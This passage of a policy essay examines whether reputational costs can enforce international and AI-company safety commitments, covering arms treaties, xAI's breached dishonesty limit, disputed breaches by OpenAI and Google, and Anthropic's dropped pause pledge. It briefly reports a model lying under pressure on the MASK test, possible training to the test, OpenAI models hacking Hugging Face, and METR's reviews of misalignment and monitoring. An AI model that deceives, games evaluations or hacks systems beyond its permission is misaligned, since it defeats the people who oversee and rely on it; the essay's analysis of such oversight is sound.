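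These results are good evidence that reputational costs can be large without a court or an organized boycott. They are also evidence against treating the cost as fixed. Most theoretical models assume that every lender shuts out a defaulter, but in practice some leave for good and others see an opportunity. In Graf von Luckner and Horn's model, a government that has recently settled a default is more tempted to default again, because it has fewer creditors left to lose and so less at stake than a government that can still sell bonds to the public.

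Lenders that know little about a borrower may rely on someone who knows more. *Bonds and Brands* argues that investors paid more for a foreign government's bonds when a leading bank issued them. Indarte (2022), in *Bad News Bankers*, studied defaults between 1869 and 1914 and found that other governments' bond prices moved with the defaulter's six times as strongly if the same bank had issued both. A default made investors doubt the bank's other bonds, so banks had a reason to monitor their borrowers. An auditor that certified many AI developers might have a similar incentive if customers noticed its mistakes.

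### Ratings and public criticism

Ratings of states are probably the best evidence that an outside body can deliberately create reputational pressure. The US State Department publishes a yearly report that grades other countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once they appeared in the report, and that those on a watch list for poor performers did so faster. The department collected information, made it easy to compare, and repeated the exercise every year, without having to order anyone to pass a law.

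Part of the effect may come from the threat of an imposed sanction, since the United States can withhold some aid from countries with the lowest grade. Passing a law is also easier than stopping traffickers. A body whose ratings matter will also come under pressure to change them. In 2021, the World Bank abandoned its ranking of countries by ease of doing business after investigators found that staff had altered data to improve China's position.

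Governments also criticize one another directly, which is called naming and shaming. Its effects are hard to measure from history because governments choose whom to criticize partly for political reasons. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) avoided this problem with survey experiments. They asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. Each person read that the government had then cut emissions by 25 percent, by 5 percent or not at all. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table gives the share who approved of the government's conduct.

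| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government would gain 9 points of approval by keeping its whole promise instead of a fifth of it. If other countries criticized it only when it fell short, the gain would be about 30 points. Criticism made almost no difference when the government did nothing, because people already disapproved. An observer who looked only at the effect of criticism would therefore conclude that partial compliance lowered approval more than doing nothing.

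The government could also limit the damage through its reply. Criticism of the 5 percent cut reduced approval by 8 points instead of 22 when the government apologized and promised to do more, and by 16 points when it accused other countries of meddling. This defiant reply helped with Republicans and independents but backfired with Democrats, so a leader's best reply depends on whose support the leader needs.

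Respondents were reacting to an imaginary case, and everyone in the criticism group read about the criticism, which many voters would miss in real life. Disapproval of a policy also may not make a leader lose an election, and such audience costs might do little to restrain a state with decisive AI superiority. People who work on climate policy are fairly optimistic about naming and shaming, however. In a survey described in UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 57 percent expected it to substantially affect their own country's climate performance.

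Human rights research gives more reason for caution, because publicity can reward a violation. According to Tingley and Tomz, Rochelle Terman's work shows that people often take foreign condemnation as an attack on their country's standing. Politicians can encourage that reaction, and leaders may respond by committing more of the abuses that drew the criticism.

The effect of criticism can also depend on who makes it. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shame*, studied the reviews in which members of the United Nations comment on each other's human rights records. Governments responded better to criticism from allies, but allies were also more lenient, so the most effective criticism was scarce. Tingley and Tomz found no such pattern for climate policy, where criticism lowered approval by 13 to 19 points whether it came from allies, other countries or both. These studies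 do not show which pattern would apply to public criticism used to enforce an AI treaty.

### States that sign what they already mean to do

High rates of compliance are weak evidence that reputation, or anything else about a treaty, changes what states do, because states tend to sign agreements that require what they already intend to do. This is known as the selection problem. Guzman imagines a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Both would comply fully, but neither would have invaded without the treaty.

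Suppose that, without a treaty, 50 of 100 states would never build a certain weapon and the other 50 would. A treaty bans it, and 45 states from the first group and five from the second sign. Two of those five give up the weapon because of the treaty. Now 47 of the 50 members go without the weapon, or 94 percent, compared with five of the 50 nonmembers, or 10 percent. The treaty changed the conduct of only two states, though the gap between these rates makes its effect look much larger.

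Researchers have disagreed about how far reputational costs explain compliance with treaties. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, accounted for the conditions that led governments to make the promise and found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing signatories with similar nonsignatories, and still found an effect.

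Selection can work through reputation too. Brewster notes that a government worried about its record may refuse to join a treaty with difficult targets, or insist on easier ones. A treaty could then have perfect compliance because fear of reputational loss kept out the states it most needed to restrain. But signing may also change what a country's public wants. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley and Tomz 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls when they read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets were voluntary.

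### Two arms treaties

A breach has a reputational cost only if other states observe it, agree on what happened and are willing to respond. The histories of two arms treaties show how each condition can fail.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972, bans developing and producing biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, so signing required little of it. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization.

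Other members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not reliably observe whether the Soviet Union was complying with it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach of the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. The treaty allowed members to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

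Better information also led to little public response. In 1989, a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the program. American and British leaders, who then had a great deal to gain from good relations with Mikhail Gorbachev, raised the matter with him privately. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. This is an extreme case of Brewster's point about governments, because the people who had chosen to cheat were not the ones who had to deal with the consequences.

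In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, and each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and factories. Under the treaty's terms, these inspections ended in 2001.

In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American intelligence had detected the tests long after inspections ended, but the two sides could not agree on the facts. Russia maintained that the missile's range was under 500 kilometers and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. It put the missile on display in January 2019, but the United States replied that looking at a parked missile could not show how far it would fly. The treaty had a joint commission for disputes but no neutral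 judge.

America's NATO allies accepted its account, yet for years the response was mainly diplomatic protests and restrictions on two Russian companies. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. This resembled the last step of grim trigger, but losing the treaty was a weak punishment. Russian leaders had complained for years that it banned missiles that Russia's neighbors were free to build, and American officials wanted to match China, which had never been a party.

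## The record of AI companies' safety promises

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, long enough for researchers to trace the consequences of some of them. Some breaches go unnoticed, and others draw criticism but don't change how customers, employees and investors deal with the company. The company incurs a reputational cost only when some of these people act on the breach.

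### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, and telling the public what their models could and could not do. The White House attached no penalties and set up no way to check compliance. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien questioned how much force the promises would have without new legislation.

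Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined last, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

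The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. By contrast, all 16 reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues note that market forces encourage such reports. A company attracts customers by describing its model's abilities. Customers have less reason to ask how well it guards the weights, because a thief might use a stolen model against anyone.

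Wang and colleagues based these scores only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero whenever they found too little evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights well but keep the details secret so as not to help thieves. A zero for security could therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. As long as outsiders cannot tell which, a company that neglects security will have no worse a reputation than one that keeps good security secret.

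High scores can also be misleading. Many companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images because they did not make any. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the first group was already doing. This would be the same selection problem that affects studies of treaties, and we cannot tell from the scores what any company would have done without the commitments.

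### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more signed later. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France. A safety framework states which risks a company will test for and what it will do if they appear. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep its risks below limits set in advance.

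Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. In February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' promises, announced that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short in some way. The announcement named Mistral, Meta and xAI (EIN Presswire, 2025). By the end of that year, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with published frameworks, leaving eight of the 20 signatories without one. Mistral still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

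A published framework may contain little that outsiders can check, although one company did publish a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) had placeholders such as "X%" where safety thresholds should have been. The company gave itself until May 10 to finish the framework and missed that date too. The Midas Project noticed within days, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

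In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. Nolan, who covered the release in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), asked the company whether a report existed and got no answer. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

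xAI was much quicker to deal with a different problem that month. After an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler, the company apologized. When Grok 4 showed similar behavior, xAI changed the model's instructions and published the details. Users could read the offensive remarks for themselves, whereas few of them would have noticed a missing safety report.

The finished framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), appeared on August 20, around the same time as the company's first safety report. Under the framework, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report for a new coding model, gave the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9 percent.

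xAI did not mention the limit in that report. It wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". A blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, soon pointed out the breach. When the post's author republished it a week later, xAI had not replied.

This is the clearest breach in the record, because both the promise and the evidence that it was broken come from xAI. People who follow AI safety closely responded with criticism. By then, xAI had missed two deadlines and released a major model without a safety report, so the breach may have surprised few of them. In Guzman's theory of treaties, a breach that others already expect does little further damage to the violator's reputation.

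Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is a dishonesty rate. Criticism may have made xAI more careful. The company may also have trained the model with the test in mind, which could have improved its score without making it more honest.

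xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published in December, still described the company's thresholds as quantitative. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect the following June, gives no figure for dishonesty in its sections on loss of control and acceptable risk. Without a figure, outsiders would find it much harder to identify a similar breach.

### Two disputed breaches

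OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* described it as the first model OpenAI was treating as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, and said the company was activating the safeguards its framework set for that level. Within a week, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the ones meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

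OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found the wording unambiguous.

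A new California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the dispute could also lead to a fine. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Customers who wanted to respond had to choose between two readings of a technical document, with no neutral judge to help them. The United States and Russia were in a similar position when they disagreed about the range of a missile.

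The second dispute began on February 12, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult scientific problems. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to re-evaluate a model after any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

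The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by the existing evaluations, and later added that further evaluations had confirmed Deep Think was safe. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Google, the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted in Deep Think the week before. Gallagher infers that the public had been using a new model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of an old one.

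If Google did the further evaluations before the launch, it may have done the safety work and only published it late, but outsiders could not check this at the time. The strongest evidence against Google's first answer came from its own announcement a week later. By then the new safety report was available and customers had little left to demand. If Google had waited several months to release Gemini 3.1 Pro, outsiders might have had little reason to question that answer.

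### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its best-known commitment, "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 without that commitment, so nobody had to detect the change. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

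People disagree about whether this was a breach. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A reader replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and said the company should be accountable for keeping it. The change could therefore destroy far more trust among people who had believed those employees than among people who had read the warning.

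According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic alone slowed down, less responsible companies could take the lead. Anthropic would then be like a player who keeps an agreement while the other player cheats.

The old promise also gave rivals little reason to slow down, because Anthropic would have paused regardless of what they did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Conditional promises can support cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, but someone has to cooperate first. The Future of Life Institute notes that although Google DeepMind's chief executive, Anthropic and OpenAI have all endorsed the option of a pause, no company has committed to move first.

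Karnofsky gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. The old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous delay. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but the incentive matters for any agreement that relies on developers to assess themselves. If customers and investors had been ready to punish Anthropic severely for failing to pause, the company would have had even more reason to conclude that its models were not yet dangerous.

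Anthropic's reputation for safety was the strongest in the industry, so in theory it had the most to lose. The change attracted a lot of attention. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about how far the company had broken its word, and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Neither response took any business away from Anthropic.

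One reason may be that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, as the Future of Life Institute found. A customer who wanted to punish Anthropic by leaving would have struggled to find another leading developer with a firmer promise. The regulator in the earlier example failed to foresee this situation.

### Customers, contracts and staff

Gallagher describes the conduct of all four companies but does not report that any of them lost customers, staff, investors or contracts because of it. Any such losses may have gone unnoticed, since companies rarely publish their customers' reasons for leaving and fast growth can hide losses. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year shortly after it dropped the promise to pause, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it would have grown faster had it kept the promise.

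In the clearest case of a lost contract in the record, the company lost it for keeping its safety rules, not for breaking them. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. A reputation for keeping safety rules is worth money only with people who want the rules, and this customer wanted them removed.

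News reports described users moving from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI's and Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. If many users moved and stayed, this would be the best example so far of consumers punishing an AI developer for its conduct. But the app downloads and rankings usually cited in such stories are poor measures of how much business OpenAI lost, because people can install Claude and keep paying for ChatGPT, or cancel ChatGPT and come back a month later.

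How long users stay away matters as much as how many leave. Suppose a million subscribers paying $20 a month cancel. If they all return after two months, the company loses $40 million in revenue, but if they stay away for two years, it loses $480 million. The episode is evidence that some users cared, but showing that OpenAI suffered a lasting loss would require reliable figures on paying customers over many months.

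The episode would also be an odd test of whether customers reward companies that keep their promises. Anyone who switched to Claude when Anthropic's refusal made the news did so within days of the company dropping its most famous safety commitment, the promise to pause. A company can have several reputations, as Downs and Jones argue states can, and these users may have cared much more about weapons and surveillance than about how Anthropic would handle dangerous capabilities.

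Employees know more than customers and are harder to replace, so their departure could hurt a developer badly. The Future of Life Institute mentions dissent among Google DeepMind's employees over military contracts, but dissent does a company little harm unless people resign, work less or turn down jobs. Some companies also make it risky for staff to speak out. The institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars people from disparaging the company, and of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Such restrictions weaken reputational pressure by discouraging employees from responding to a company's conduct and by keeping outsiders from learning about it.

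Harm to users has had more tangible consequences. The Future of Life Institute cites a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety and a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google. Court-ordered damages are imposed sanctions, and these cases have identifiable victims with a reason to sue. Nobody can yet identify a victim of xAI's breach of its dishonesty limit. The studies of corporate misconduct found a similar difference between harm to customers and harm to other people.

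### Conduct after bad publicity

Companies may respond to criticism to avoid losing business, even if they have not lost any yet. xAI published its framework and first safety report about five weeks after Nolan reported that Grok 4 had none. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month, the company called for California to strengthen the AI safety law that it had lobbied against a year earlier. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought OpenAI might be trying to hold back competitors, and added that the request could help it reassure regulators and investors. If reassurance was part of the motive, OpenAI thought its reputation was worth protecting, though supporting a law is much easier than delaying a model.

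Safety ratings allow a more systematic comparison. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to early June. The table compares the overall grades of five of these companies with their grades in the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered in December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
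| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

(The 2026 report's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its tables give a C.)

Meta's improvement is the most encouraging result for supporters of ratings. It published a more detailed framework and did more testing. But the reviewers also noticed that its attitude changed after its leadership changed, and all five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The ratings may therefore have had little to do with Meta's improvement.

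xAI's conduct fits the opposite prediction. After its poor grade in December, it failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell further. Sellers on eBay similarly seem to have taken less care once they had lost a clean record. A company near the bottom of a ranking may decide that it has little left to protect, or that answering questions only gives its critics more material. Other explanations are possible, since xAI may simply have had other priorities.

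Anthropic kept the top grade despite the reviewers' criticism of its retreat, partly because the overall grade is the average of six subject grades and only one covers safety frameworks. Lowering that one by a whole letter would reduce the overall score by about 0.17 on a scale that runs to 4.3. A rating that combines many kinds of conduct gives a company little reason to keep one expensive promise if it does well on the rest, and a customer who looks only at the overall grade would not know that anything had changed.

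The grades and the criticism suggest that publicity has affected what AI companies publish more than what they are willing to give up. Four of the five companies weakened their promises to pause while outsiders were watching them more closely than ever. Those promises could have forced a company to delay a valuable product, whereas writing a longer framework takes only staff time.

### What share prices could add

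Until recently, investors' reactions were especially hard to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised money privately, so their valuations changed only when they sold new shares, often months apart. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but their share prices also reflect their large advertising businesses. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives researchers a daily share price for a company whose main business is AI, which makes event studies of its safety record possible.

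These studies will need either large effects or many cases. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its shares typically move 3 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market or to safety. Researchers could not confidently distinguish a fall of less than about 6 percent, or $60 billion, from ordinary movement. With nine similar events, they could detect an average fall of about 2 percent. One company is unlikely to commit nine comparable breaches, and if it did, investors would probably come to expect them. The listing also came too late for researchers to measure how investors reacted to Anthropic's decision to drop the promise to pause.

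A fall in the share price might also reflect an expected product delay, and the price could even rise if investors thought the company would earn more without its safety promise.

### The breaches that never happened

Even perfect data on the consequences of each breach would leave out the breaches that reputation prevented. Suppose ten developers could each skip a safety test they had promised to do. Fear of bad publicity stops eight. The other two skip the test, one is caught, and its customers do nothing. An observer who sees only this one unpunished breach would conclude that reputation is useless, although it prevented eight others.

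Now suppose that the same eight developers would have done the test anyway because they found it useful. Reputation then achieved nothing, but an observer who counts breaches and punishments would see the same record. In both cases, the developers that are caught are a misleading sample. They are the ones that reputation failed to deter, perhaps because they correctly expected that nobody would respond.

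The record is therefore better evidence of how weak the response to known breaches is than of how well reputation deters breaches overall. Researchers could learn more about deterrence by comparing similar promises that differ in how easily outsiders can check them, or by comparing a company's conduct before and after a promise becomes easier to check. The most direct evidence would be internal company records of models delayed, tests repeated and shortcuts rejected because someone warned that the public might find out.

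## What an AI safety agreement can set and what it cannot

Drafters of an AI safety agreement have to choose its terms long before researchers can study such records, but they can work out what each term would change. Most terms affect one of five quantities: the gain from a breach (g), the loss in each later round (L), the chance of detection (q), the number of rounds before others respond (k) and the weight of the next round (δ).

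| What drafters can set | What it changes | What other people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | q, and the chance of a false alarm | Whether the rule is worth defending |
| Who inspects, and what they may see | q | Whether to trust the inspectors |
| How soon findings become public | k | Whether to act on them |
| How often parties report | k, and how much a cheat gains before discovery | How candid to be |
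| Which benefits members may withdraw | Part of L | Whether to withdraw them |

Drafters do not control the rest of L. Customers may not care about a breach that endangers only strangers, and members may not carry out a response that would also hurt themselves. Each company also has a reason to leave the policing to the others, which is second-order free-riding. None of the four steps in the White House accord rewards a company for policing the others, although President Trump said of the companies that signed it, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

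Drafters also have little influence on δ. They can avoid creating a known last round by leaving out an expiry date, but they cannot make the future matter to a developer that expects to win the race before anyone can respond.

### One promise in three agreements

Suppose again that A and B promise not to train any system above a set capability level until they pass a list of tests. Both follow grim trigger, g and L are 1, and δ is 0.8. If A detects a breach with probability q and responds k rounds later, B's expected reputational cost is

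qδᵏL/(1 − δ).

The drafters are considering three agreements:

- *A public pledge.* Nobody inspects. Outsiders discover one breach in five, and A responds four rounds after the breach. B expects to lose 0.2 × 0.8⁴ × 5, or 0.41 points, which is less than the 1 point it gains.
- *A pledge with inspection.* Inspectors find four breaches in five and publish in time for A to respond in the next round. B expects to lose 0.8 × 0.8 × 5, or 3.2 points, so it keeps the promise.
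- *A pledge with inspection and a deposit.* Each developer also leaves assets with an escrow agent, who keeps them if the inspectors report a breach.

To deter a breach, the deposit must be at least

g/(qδ) − L/(1 − δ).

The table shows what happens if the gain from cheating rises fivefold, if δ falls to 0.4, or both.

| g | δ | Expected loss, pledge alone | Expected loss, with inspection | Smallest deposit if A responds | Smallest deposit if nobody responds |
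|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 3.2 | none | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

The pledge fails in every row, and inspection without a deposit works only in the top row. Better inspectors would not make it work when g is 5, because even certain detection would raise the expected loss to only 4 points. At a δ of 0.4, the loss of 0.53 is an overestimate, because neither developer would cooperate without a deposit.

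A large enough deposit works in every row, but inspection still matters. With g at 5 and δ at 0.8, a deposit added to the bare pledge would have to be at least 56 points instead of 2.8, because B would probably never forfeit it.

The last column assumes that A and everyone else do not change their behavior after B cheats. B must then replace the deposit after losing it, or B could cheat freely from then on. A cautious drafter would use this column, since nobody can guarantee that others will respond to cheating.

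A deposit has another advantage near the end of a race. A can punish B only if there is another round, but the escrow agent can keep the deposit either way. Suppose δ is 0.4 because there is an even chance of another round and B values a point next year at 0.8 of a point today. The smallest deposit in the bottom row, if A responds, then falls from 14 points to 7. As with escrow between states, the deposit works only if the agent can resist a winner who wants the assets back.

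More frequent reporting may sometimes replace a deposit. Suppose B's gain of 5 points builds up evenly over a year, δ is 0.8, and inspectors report every six months and still catch four breaches in five. B gains 2.5 points before A responds and expects to lose 3.4, so the agreement holds. More frequent reporting does not help if one short training run brings the whole gain.

### What disclosure laws add

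California's SB 53, the law behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and follow them. New York's RAISE Act requires the same, and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. These rules give outsiders a text to check a company's conduct against, which makes some breaches easier to detect.

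But Gallagher points out that companies still write the frameworks and judge their own compliance, with no independent check. Outsiders can compare a framework only with what the company chooses to publish. The two state laws also require companies to report serious safety incidents to officials, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Officials may therefore learn of an incident quickly while customers do not.

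The fines add little deterrence by themselves, because SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in early 2026, takes in that much in about 26 minutes. In the example, a fine this small is close to having no deposit at all, so the law's effect on a large developer depends mostly on how other people react to an official finding.

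A duty to follow published promises can also encourage vague ones. According to Gallagher, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law instead of submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy were not legally binding. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the framework would probably find that it had.

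Gallagher's remedy is to have someone else write the standards. In American financial auditing, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of meeting them. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

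Ball's objection is stronger against detailed technical rules than against rules about how companies word their promises. An agreement could require every promise to name a test, a limit and a date, and let each company choose its own. Some would choose lax limits, but customers and rivals could compare the limits, and a breach like xAI's would be easy to recognize. Removing the number from a promise, as xAI appears to have done, would also breach the agreement.

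### What inspectors can find and publish

Some of the information outsiders would need is legitimately secret, such as how a company protects its models from theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out any significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The detection rate may therefore be lower than 80 percent when a developer is trying to hide a breach. If it were 40 percent, inspection would still deter a breach that gains the developer 1 point when δ is 0.8, but the deposit needed to deter a breach that gains 5 points would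 rise from 2.8 points to 10.6.

Auditors with access to confidential material can still correct a misleading impression. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the confidential version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they guessed that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

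Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason, and kept believing it after more capable models had made it false. The METR researchers were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

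A second review found a similar gap. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

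METR published that review on November 5, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the earlier pace, a developer makes about as much progress in 16 weeks as it previously made in 32. Drafters who set a publication deadline should therefore consider how much progress a developer can make before then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend withdrawing them automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

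Readers also had to take much of METR's work on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions may well have protected real trade secrets, but they left outsiders with a verdict whose value depends on METR's reputation.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR. METR's willingness to publish disagreements with Anthropic is some evidence of independence. But an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to be careful about criticizing the company, so an agreement should not let the inspected company end an inspection on its own.

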